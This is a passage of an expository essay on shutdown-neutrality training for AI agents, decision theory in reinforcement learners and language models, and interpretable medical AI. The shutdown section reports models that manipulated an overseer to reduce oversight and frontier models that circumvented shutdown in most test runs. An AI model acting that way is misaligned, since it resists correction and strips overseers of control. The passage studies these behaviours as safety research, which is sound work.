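| A2C networks, new boards | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.000 | 0.966 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
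| Qwen3-8B | 0.009 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.709 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

The DReST networks were more useful than the ordinary ones on new boards, although the ordinary ones did better on the training boards. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST networks from fitting the training boards too closely.

Random choice can have more than one cause, so high neutrality alone doesn't establish a gap in the model's preferences. *Utility Engineering* treats a language model that chooses one outcome 84 per cent of the time as having a noisy preference, whereas under Thornley's definition the same model has no preference. Slightly improving one option can distinguish a noisy preference from a gap. If Llama-3.2-3B had a noisy preference for coins, it should have leaned further towards the longer run as that run's coin grew more valuable. But it split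 its choices almost evenly on each of a thousand test questions with varying coin values. That looks like a gap, though only over a modest range of values.

### Whether neutrality carries over to shutdown

The harder test is whether systems trained on choices whose outcomes were certain become neutral about probabilities. Cullen and colleagues tested versions of Llama-3.2-3B on 100 questions in which the model could earn more by influencing a human overseer and so reducing oversight. The model trained on coins alone chose to influence the overseer 91 per cent of the time, and the DReST model 47 per cent. This is a large drop, but a model that had learned only to answer at random would score about 50 per cent.

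The June study can distinguish between these. It contains 500 questions like the one about the speech, where changing the odds of shutdown raises the expected score but lowers the score for every length. Training reduced Qwen's average probability of changing the odds from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama-3.1's from 0.42 to 0.23. Llama's average started below one half and moved further from it, which an increase in randomness wouldn't explain. The share of questions on which changing the odds was the more probable answer fell from 59 per cent to 0.6 per cent for Qwen, and from 53 per cent to zero for Llama.

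How reassuring this is depends on how people run the model. If they always take its most probable answer, the trained Qwen almost never gives something up to delay shutdown. If they draw answers according to their probabilities, as is common, it still does so about three times in ten. Strict neutrality requires it never to do so. The questions also include the exact effect of each choice on the odds, which a system at work would have to estimate for itself.

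### The price and the need

Thorstad objects that neutrality makes an agent collect less. In the first gridworld, an agent that always pressed the button would collect 3 each time, while a perfectly neutral agent averages 2.5, yet both score 1 for usefulness. If the coin in the long run were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes. The man treats whether he goes to jail as fixed, although his choice affects it, and the agent does the same with the length of its run.

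Thornley and his co-authors accept this drawback because an agent that reliably chose the longer run might also resist shutdown. They still expect neutral systems to be useful, since they would work like someone who is certain that nothing she does can change when she will die. Training can also give them a preference for finishing tasks sooner. The drawback seems small for a bounded task like drafting a speech, but it could be serious for a system that must keep running to do its job. For example, a flood monitor with a failing power supply would have no reason to use any resources on a repair whose only effect was to keep it running.

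Whether such training is worth its drawback depends on how likely advanced systems are to resist shutdown without it, and Thorstad thinks the case that they would resist is incomplete. Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A dog prefers eating something foul to leaving it, but may still drop it when told to. Likewise, a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would go badly, and an agent with any concern for people's wishes would treat it as a reason to stop. Anyone who predicts resistance must also argue that advanced systems will lack that concern or misread the evidence.

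Experiments partly support both sides. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad reasonably concludes that confusion about instructions explains much of the behaviour, and that a study in which no harm was at stake is weak evidence about catastrophes. But Thornley intends neutrality as a backup safeguard for systems whose goals have gone wrong, and evidence that most present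 models obey clear requests doesn't establish how those systems would behave.

A second line of defence is useful only if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that training an agent to be reliably neutral might be as hard as giving it the right goals. They hope it will be easier, because designers can observe the length of a run directly and so reward it accurately, and because the pattern is simple enough to carry over to new situations. So far it has carried over only partly. Qwen and Llama-3.1 were almost perfectly neutral on new tasks with certain outcomes, but when outcomes were uncertain, they gave the wrong answer an average probability of 0.30 and 0.23 respectively.

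## Newcomb's problem and what training rewards

Thorstad's tax evader goes wrong because he treats whether he goes to jail as fixed, although his choice affects it. Decision theorists disagree about a different kind of case, in which a choice can't affect something but is a reliable sign of it. In such cases "the option with the best expected outcome" has two meanings, which can favour different options. Training can push a system towards choosing according to one of these meanings even if its designers never considered the question.

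### Two expected values

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist who devised it. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before she chooses, a predictor puts the million in the opaque box if he expects her to take only that box, and leaves it empty if he expects her to take both. He is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice she makes.

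| | He expected one box | He expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The sailor in the first example used the same probabilities for sailing and for staying at home, because her choice told her nothing about the hull. Here the player's choice is strong evidence about the opaque box. Suppose she calculates with the probability of each state given the act, and counts each dollar as one unit of utility:

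$$V(\text{one})=0.99\times 1{,}000{,}000+0.01\times 0=990{,}000$$

$$V(\text{both})=0.01\times 1{,}001{,}000+0.99\times 1{,}000=11{,}000$$

Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the higher value on this calculation, which is taking one box. Causal decision theory considers only what an act would bring about. Nothing she does now can change the contents of the box, so a causal decision theorist uses the same probability $p$ of a full box for both acts. Taking one box is then worth $1{,}000{,}000p$ and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000p+1{,}000$, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever $p$ is.

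This is a dominance argument, which favors an act because it is better in every possible state. Such arguments can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. Both theories avoid his mistake, and they disagree only when an act is a sign of a good state without helping to cause it.

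The best argument for taking one box is that one-boxers end up richer. Both sides of the debate expect them to leave with $990,000 on average, and two-boxers with $11,000. The argument doesn't need a very accurate predictor, because one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. The best argument for taking both boxes is that, whatever they contain, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking one. On this view, one-boxers are rich because the predictor gave them a better pair of boxes, and the problem rewards irrational people.

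Causal decision theorists can accept that someone who expects to face Newcomb's problem should train herself to take one box. If she does so before the prediction, her disposition causes the predictor to fill the box. They can call this training rational and still call it irrational to take one box later. Kenny Easwaran, in the *Synthese* issue that Liu and colleagues edited, classifies decision theories partly by the points of intervention whose causal role matters to rationality under each theory.

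If a firm builds a program to play for it, and the predictor then studies the program, the firm's choice of program causes the prediction. Under both theories, the firm should therefore build a one-boxer, even though the theories differ on what the program should do once the boxes have been set out. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, observes more generally that the right decision theory for a person may not be the right one to build into a machine. He cites arguments that both theories recommend that their followers switch to slightly different theories.

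### Predictable programs

Anyone with a copy of a program can run it to see what it will choose, whereas no one can predict people's choices with 99 per cent accuracy in a case like this. Oesterheld points out that successful software normally exists in many copies. This makes it easy to set up Newcomb's problem and its close relative, the prisoner's dilemma against a twin. Suppose two copies each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point, and if both defect, each earns nothing. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. A copy earns one more point by defecting, whatever the other does, but two copies that reason alike will probably make the same choice, so that both earn 1 or both earn 0.

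Prediction can also be informal. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) describes a firm that tests its self-driving car by choosing at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which mode the car is in, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. Careful days have fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys, so the firm makes all its cars careful. Drivers then learn that these cars always give way, and start cutting them off. Journeys take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

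The trial correctly measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day but couldn't measure the effect of being known to drive carefully every day. Recommendation systems have a similar problem. Someone who would enjoy a cat video may skip it because she expects the system to fill her page with similar videos, so the success of a recommendation depends partly on the system's general policy.

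### What reinforcement learners settle on

Bell and colleagues studied value-based reinforcement learners, which keep an estimate of the reward to expect from each action. These learners mostly take the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally try others. In their version of Newcomb's problem, a full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5. The predictor knows the probability $p$ with which the learner takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that same probability. The expected rewards are

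$$R(\text{one})=10p,\qquad R(\text{both})=10p+5$$

and the learner's average reward is

$$p\cdot 10p+(1-p)(10p+5)=5+5p$$

The average is highest, at 10, if the learner always takes one box. But suppose a learner that nearly always takes one box tries taking both. The opaque box is almost certainly full, so the learner gets 15 instead of 10 and raises its estimate of the reward for taking both. As it takes both more often, the predictor fills the box less often, and the average reward for either action falls. Taking both still earns 5 more than taking one, so the learner takes both more and more often, until it always does and earns 5 instead of 10.

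Philosophers already had a concept, ratifiability, for the kind of policy where this process can stop. Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, introduced it to deal with Newcomb's problem (Skyrms 1990, *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*). Roughly, an act is ratifiable if it is optimal given that one has chosen it. One-boxing is not ratifiable, because a player who has settled on it should expect the opaque box to be full and would get an extra $1,000 by taking both.

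Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward when the environment is responding to that policy. Their main theorem is that any policy a learner settles on must be strongly ratifiable, provided that the learner eventually takes only the actions it rates highest and that its estimates become accurate when its policy settles. Otherwise the learner would eventually rate some other action higher and abandon the policy. In Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is the only strongly ratifiable policy.

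A ratifiable policy need not be a good one. Suppose a learner plays a game against an opponent that follows the same policy. They earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Always choosing B is ratifiable, because the learner would earn nothing if it switched to A while its opponent still chose B. The learner could therefore stay with B, even though always choosing A would earn it twice as much.

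The theorem depends on continued exploration. A learner that stops trying the alternatives early only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Always taking one box meets that condition trivially, so this learner could keep one-boxing and collecting 10 because it never properly found out what taking both boxes would earn.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a man must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he predicts the man will be. If survival is worth 10 and death 0, the best policy is to toss a fair coin, which averages 5. That is also the only ratifiable policy, and so the only one that a common kind of learner could settle on. But this learner takes its top-rated action except for a small and shrinking share of random tries, so it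 never settles on giving both cities an even chance.

Another common kind, the softmax learner, varies its action probabilities smoothly with its estimates, so it can settle on a mixture of actions. Bell and colleagues tested it in a version where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. It reliably learned the best policy, going to Aleppo two thirds of the time, if its randomness decreased slowly enough. But they also proved that such a learner almost never settles in a three-action problem they constructed. They simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, where the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning, and learners of both kinds kept changing their play. Bell and colleagues suspect that the changes would never stop, but could not prove it.

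These learners don't follow causal decision theory in any deeper sense, since they have no concept of cause. Whether they learn to take one box or two depends on what the predictor can foresee. In the version above, he knows only the learner's probabilities, so he can't foresee on which occasions it will experiment. If he instead predicts each actual choice with 99 per cent accuracy, including the random ones, then taking both boxes usually yields $1,000 and taking one usually yields a million. The average payoffs are then close to $11,000 for two boxes and $990,000 for one, and the learner learns to take one box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that unmodified learners in a version of Newcomb's problem learned the action that maximises expected utility, and suggests adding techniques from causal decision theory for situations where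 that isn't wanted. So the same algorithm can learn either choice, and its designers may not know which until they know how the predictor works.

One remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. A learner that compared "always take one box" with "always take both" would record 10 for the first and 5 for the second. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners came to prefer the policy with the highest evidential value, but they say it is unclear how practical this is. There are vastly more possible policies than actions, and testing a driving policy properly would mean waiting for other drivers to get used to it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also cites their theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and provides a planner for small bandit and Newcomb-like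 problems. Bell and colleagues expect practical methods to extend value-based learning and correct its failures, since most real environments respond mainly to a system's actions and only slightly to its policy.

### When an overseer gives the score

An agent that tries to maximise an overseer's score may use evidential or causal expectations, and so may the overseer. Oesterheld shows that if their decision theories differ, what the overseer can see of the results determines whose theory describes the agent's behaviour.

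If the overseer sees how much money the agent has won, she learns nothing more about the amount from its choice, so evidential and causal overseers give the same score. The agent is in effect maximising money, and its own decision theory determines how many boxes it takes.

Now suppose the winnings go into an account that the overseer can't see, so she has to score the choice without knowing the payout. An evidential overseer scores taking one box at 990,000 and taking both at 11,000. A causal overseer who thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty scores taking one box at 500,000 and taking both at 501,000. The agent's choice directly causes its score, so evidential and causal agents both pick the option with the higher score, and the overseer's theory determines which option that is.

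Once the agent has taken both boxes, even a causal overseer agrees that it has probably won only $1,000. If she sets the reward to her honest estimate of the winnings, she teaches the agent to take one box, which she considers irrational. To teach it to take both, she has to give a reward of 501,000 for a choice that she believes wins about $11,000 on average.

Oesterheld concludes that designers who want an agent's choices to follow the overseer's decision theory should have her give the score before she sees any results. The scores will then be less accurate, which may slow learning. His proof covers single decisions by an agent that already has beliefs and a decision theory, so it doesn't show what an agent would learn from such scores over time. Still, people who rate a language model's advice usually don't see how the advice turns out. They are in the position of the overseer who can't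 see the account, and their ratings may favour a decision theory they have never thought about.

### Skill and attitude in language models

Researchers can ask a language model which theory it favours in Newcomb's problem. A model that takes one box might find the evidential argument convincing, or it might have misunderstood the causal one. DTBench, a set of handcrafted multiple-choice questions that Oesterheld and others introduced in 2024, is designed to separate these explanations. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, 407 of its questions test skill and have correct answers that don't depend on which theory one favours. Random guessing scores 40 per cent. Another 130 questions test attitudes, such as whether the model recommends one-boxing, and have no correct answers.

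The leading models answer nearly all the skill questions correctly. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98 per cent of them right. Confusion about the theories is therefore unlikely to explain such a model's attitudes.

The 2024 study found that models with more skill, and more capable models in general, were more likely to take one box. Informal tests since then fit this pattern. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reports that every model its author tried in June 2025 took one box, and treats this as some evidence that one-boxing is the smart position for an AI. This evidence is weak because the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, so their answers are not independent. Their developers may also have trained them in ways that affect both skill and attitude.

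One-boxing doesn't by itself show that a model favours evidential decision theory. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* also tested models from early 2026 on the Smoking Lesion, a problem in which smoking is harmless but a hereditary condition causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Causal decision theory recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it, while a simple evidential calculation recommends abstaining because smoking is a sign of the condition. The models took one box but chose to smoke, so neither causal decision theory nor the simple evidential calculation fits both answers.

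Functional decision theory fits both. It tells an agent to choose as if it were deciding what its decision procedure outputs everywhere that procedure runs, including in a predictor's model of the agent. The predictor's forecast depends on that procedure, but a hereditary condition doesn't. Some evidential theorists would also smoke, arguing that a person who notices her craving already has the evidence of the condition and learns nothing more from smoking. In a later test, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as the correct one 100 times out of 100.

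That test comes from *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026), which investigates whether training can change such attitudes unintentionally. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 versions of the twin dilemma with the payoffs given above. The model gave 16 answers to each version. Each answer's grade was the average points it would earn against the other 15, and training made answers with above-average grades more likely.

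Suppose 8 of the 16 answers cooperate. A cooperating answer faces 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, and averages −0.07 points. A defecting answer faces 8 cooperators and 7 defectors, and averages 1.07. The group average is 0.5, so training makes defection more likely. The same happens in any mixed group, even though always cooperating would earn 1 point per answer and always defecting would earn nothing. As in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, training compares actions while holding the rest of the policy fixed, so it leads to a policy that earns less.

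After 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory when asked which theory is correct. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with evidential theory to agreeing only with causal theory, and 2 changed the other way. No one had trained the model on philosophical questions. But the researchers designed the environment to make the effect easy to produce, and they don't expect developers to train commercial models on anything so close to the twin dilemma. They have no estimate of how large the effect would be in ordinary training with many agents, and they think further training might easily reverse it.

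### Whether the answers predict behaviour

A model's answer to a described problem is weak evidence of how it would act in a real one. The model learns from the description that a reliable predictor exists, how accurate the predictor is and what it has done. A model negotiating for a client would have to notice for itself that the other side was running a copy of it. Even if it sincerely endorsed one-boxing, it might fail to recognise a case where the argument for one-boxing applies. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* warns that a model's stated reasons may also differ from whatever produced its answer.

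The Kimi experiment gives some idea of how much a model's opinions can differ from its play. Training rewarded defection in every mixed group and continued until the model's play stopped changing. Yet only a net 32 per cent or so of the answers that had favoured evidential theory alone switched to causal theory. Anyone who predicted the trained model's play from the remaining answers would have expected it to cooperate. The model's answers also depended on how the question was worded. Before training, it never agreed in 20 attempts that cooperating in a twin dilemma is irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18. But when asked whether LessWrong, an online forum whose users mostly favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it said no all 20 times both before and after training.

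A model's choices in games are better evidence of how it makes decisions than its opinions about decision theories. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. They found that cooperation depended on whether a model inferred that the other player's policy was correlated with its own. Models sometimes seem to favour copies of themselves, but they cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs. This is hard to explain as loyalty to copies, but it fits an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the other player's. Causal decision theory would recommend ignoring the correlation in a single round of the twin dilemma.

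The models also differed substantially from one another, so a result for one is a poor guide to another. In these games, as in the questionnaires, the researchers had set up the situation for the model. A firm that wants to know how its negotiating agent will treat a copy of itself would learn more by having the two negotiate an ordinary contract, first without telling either that the other is a copy, and then again after telling them.

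## Pneumonia triage and breast screening

Decision theorists disagree about whether someone facing Newcomb's problem should consider what an act is evidence of or only what it causes. Hospital records raise a related difficulty because they show how patients with a certain condition fared, but not how they would have fared under different care. A network trained on such records can predict deaths very well and still give dangerous advice. One safeguard is to test whether patients do better when doctors use the network. If they do, it is reasonable to ask whether anyone also needs to know how the network works.

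### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's chance of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) revisits that project. The project measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of records, neural networks scored 0.86, and logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted risk factors, scored 0.77. On a second set, the networks led by about 0.02. The researchers still decided to use logistic regression for real patients.

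They did so because of a third, less accurate program, which learned rules that people could read. One was that patients with asthma are less likely to die of pneumonia. Caruana retells the story in AAAS's conference summary, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, which says the doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma such a serious risk that asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to hospital, often to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others, but without it they would have been in much greater danger.

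The readable program had found this pattern, so the networks almost certainly had too. Their high test scores were no evidence that they were safe to use, because the test records came from the same hospitals as the training records. A model that had learned the asthma rule would rank those patients better than one that hadn't.

### A prediction and the effect of acting on it

A correct prediction can lead to the wrong action, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a hospital admits patients whose predicted risk of death is above 6 per cent and sends the rest home. Two patients arrive, one with asthma and one without.

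| Invented figures | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Share of such patients whom doctors admitted in the past | 95% | 50% |
| Risk of death if admitted | 4% | 8% |
| Risk of death if sent home | 24% | 8% |
| Death rate in the records | 5% | 8% |

The model learns the values in the last row. For the asthmatic patient it predicts 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 24 = 5 per cent, which is correct for patients like her under the care they used to get. The hospital therefore sends her home, where her risk is 24 per cent, and admits the other patient, for whom admission makes no difference.

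If survival has a utility of 1, death has a utility of 0, and a hospital stay reduces utility by 0.01, then admitting the asthmatic patient has an expected utility of 0.95 and sending her home has an expected utility of 0.76. For the other patient, the expected utility is 0.91 with admission and 0.92 without it. The rule gives the worse option for both patients, even though both predictions are accurate.

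In general, if $x$ is what the record says about a patient and $a$ is the care she receives, the model predicts

$$P(\text{death}\mid x)=\sum_a P(a\mid x)\,P(\text{death}\mid x,a)$$

The first factor on the right describes what doctors used to do. Once the hospital follows the model, doctors act differently and the prediction stops being true. To decide about one patient, a doctor needs her risk under each kind of care separately. Causal and evidential decision theory agree here, since both use the probability that she dies if the doctor sends her home.

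The model was trained to predict death under existing care, and it did so accurately. The mistake would be for the hospital to use those predictions to decide whom to admit. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that the same kind of model is fine for a health insurer, who wants to know what usually happens to such patients, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

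Adding each patient's care to the model's inputs would probably not fix the problem. The few asthmatic patients whom doctors sent home were probably the least ill, so their death rate would understate the danger to the rest. Assigning care at random would remove that bias, but Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change patients' care just to get cleaner data.

### Repairing a model that people can read

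The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural networks. They considered retraining without asthmatic patients, deleting the asthma entry, or recording asthmatic patients as deaths to reflect the care they had needed. They rejected the networks because they didn't know what else needed fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive care, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma rule, but the researchers could correct it by changing a single weight.

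Caruana and colleagues then built a more accurate model that people could still read and edit. If $p$ is the chance of death, the model calculates

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\ne j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve showing how one measurement, such as age, raises or lowers the risk score. Each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of measurements and can be drawn as a coloured map. For example, a fever above 41.5 °C adds at least one point to the score, which raises a risk of 10 per cent to at least about 23 per cent.

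Caruana and colleagues trained this model on 9,847 pneumonia patients and tested it on another 4,352. It scored 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two opaque methods. It had also learned the asthma rule, but an expert could remove the rule by redrawing one graph. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, which the original project had not noticed. They suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier and more aggressive care.

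Readability was useful here because it revealed patterns nobody had thought to look for. A researcher who already suspected the asthma rule could have found it in an opaque network by changing only the asthma entry in patients' records and comparing the outputs. The readable pneumonia model has only 56 terms, so experts can check them all. Caruana and colleagues' model for predicting hospital readmission within 30 days has more than 4,000, and they examined only the few that mattered most for individual patients.

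Experts also can't work out what should replace a term just by reading it. Setting the asthma term to zero treats asthma as irrelevant, though doctors think it increases the danger. As Caruana and colleagues acknowledge, the curves show correlations and can change when someone adds or removes a related measurement. The repaired model is safer, but the evidence for the repair comes from medical knowledge outside the data.

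### A trial of two ways of reading scans

The Swedish MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial avoided the problem with the pneumonia records by comparing women's outcomes under two procedures. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, but many countries are short of radiologists. The trial tested whether a network could safely replace many of the second readings.

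*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial's design. After each woman was scanned, a computer randomly assigned her scan to one of the two procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In the other group, a commercial network called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about a tenth of the total. The radiologists saw the score. On the riskier scans, they first looked without any marks and could then see marks on suspicious areas. The network never cleared or recalled a woman by itself.

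A safety check of the first 80,000 women found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group, so the trial continued. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for all 105,915 women in the analysis.

The main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, took longer to measure. Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final figures. In the table, sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

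| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers. The number of false alarms was nearly the same, at 772 in the AI group and 765 in the control group.

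The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept AI-supported reading if it led to at most 20 per cent more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. AI-supported reading met the criterion because the upper end of the interval was below 20 per cent, but the trial didn't establish that it reduces interval cancers.

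The additional cancers found at screening don't translate directly into lives saved either. The AI group had 76 more of these but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If that difference is accurate, most of the additional cancers would otherwise have been found at a later screening or never. Fifty-three of the 76 were invasive, and the other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers would never have caused harm, and detecting those doesn't benefit the women treated for them. About half of these 23 were high-grade, the more dangerous type, which makes early detection more likely to be useful. The published results don't include deaths.

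### The deployment decision

Whether a screening programme should adopt AI-supported reading depends on its consequences and how much they matter. Take the cost of one radiologist's reading as the unit. Let $w$ be the harm of an interval cancer, $f$ the harm of a false alarm, and $k$ the cost of running the network on one scan. Compared with two radiologists, the gain per 1,000 women is roughly

$$\Delta EU = 0.21\,w-0.1\,f+920-1000\,k$$

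The first three terms come from the trial, which recorded 0.21 fewer interval cancers, 0.1 more false alarms and 920 fewer readings per 1,000 women. The sum conservatively omits any benefit from finding additional cancers early, because nobody knows how many women this helped.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an interval cancer is as bad as the cost of 2,000 readings and a false alarm as bad as the cost of 50. The gain is then 420 − 5 + 920 − 1000$k$, so the network is worth using if it costs less than about 1.3 readings per scan. At the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, there would be 0.32 more interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the network would have to cost less than about 0.28 of a reading per scan. At that end, the procedure would be harmful even with a free network if an interval cancer counted for more than about 2,900 readings.

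Under expected utility theory, a programme should average over all the possible effects, weighted by probability, instead of planning for the unfavourable end of the interval. A programme with no strong prior opinion would put that average near the observed result, which slightly favours AI-supported reading. Giving more weight to interval cancers would then strengthen the case for AI-supported reading. The lack of a statistically significant difference is a reason to keep collecting evidence, but not to treat the two procedures as exactly equal. A programme that already had good grounds to expect harm could reasonably reach a different average.

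The price can also reverse the decision. *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*, a summary from the health economics society ISPOR, describes an economic model of a different AI product. Per 1,000 women, the product prevented an estimated 49 false alarms and 0.13 deaths from breast cancer. But each additional year of life in full health cost $303,279, more than health systems usually pay.

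### The case for validation

The calculation for MASAI uses no information about how the network recognises a tumour. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls the position behind such a calculation the Validation View. On this view, clinicians are justified in using an opaque system's output if the system has passed the same kinds of safety and reliability tests as drugs and medical devices.

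Alex John London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) is the best-known defence of using accurate medical systems that cannot be fully explained. London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that doctors often know that a treatment works before anyone knows why. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. When causes are poorly understood, a plausible explanation is a bad substitute for a test, and choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain can leave diseases undiagnosed.

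Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma offer a more general theory, computational reliabilism, in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They hold that people are justified in believing a system's results if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, explains that evidence of reliability includes formal methods, expert competence and the research culture in which the system developed, as well as performance measures. A program that claimed to detect criminals from photographs of faces would not count as reliable even if it did well on a test, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

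A computational reliabilist therefore doesn't have to approve the pneumonia networks, because doctors' knowledge that asthma is dangerous counts against using them to decide admissions. But the doctors applied that knowledge only because they had seen the rule in a readable program, and experts can't correct a system if they don't know which of its patterns to question.

Buijsman also distinguishes being justified in believing a system's output from being justified in using the system. In the asthma case, a doctor could have justifiably believed that asthmatic patients had a low death rate, but she would still have been wrong to send them home.

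A randomised trial is therefore a much better test than an AUC score, because it measures the effect of using the system. It would probably have exposed the asthma problem, but patients would have died in the trial. Researchers can read a model before any patient is at risk, so the two checks are useful at different stages.

### Readable models instead of explanations

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that designers should build models people can follow instead of opaque ones, with or without explanations. Post hoc explanations come from a simpler model that imitates the opaque one. A perfect imitation would make the opaque model unnecessary, while an imperfect one is wrong about some cases, and the user may not know which.

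Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. Many models usually fit a set of data about equally well, so a readable one is often likely to be among them. The pneumonia results support her, since Caruana and colleagues' readable model scored higher than both opaque methods they compared it with. On hospital readmissions, it scored 0.7833 and the best opaque method scored 0.7835. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

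Those results are most convincing for tables of meaningful measurements, such as age and blood pressure. A single pixel of a mammogram means nothing by itself, so an image model can't just add up one curve per input. Rudin and her collaborators have built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but a viewer still has to work out how the parts are similar. It would take another trial to find out whether such a model could match the results of the MASAI procedure. If one did, there would be little reason to prefer the opaque network. Until then, requiring a readable model could mean giving up a benefit that researchers have already measured.

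Holm defends post hoc explanations against the charge that they are bound to mislead. The ideal gas law is not exactly true of any real gas, but it helps people understand how gases behave. A simplified account of a network might likewise be accurate enough for a particular purpose. But scientists have tested where the gas law holds, and Holm accepts that the real challenge is to test explanations of networks in a similar way.

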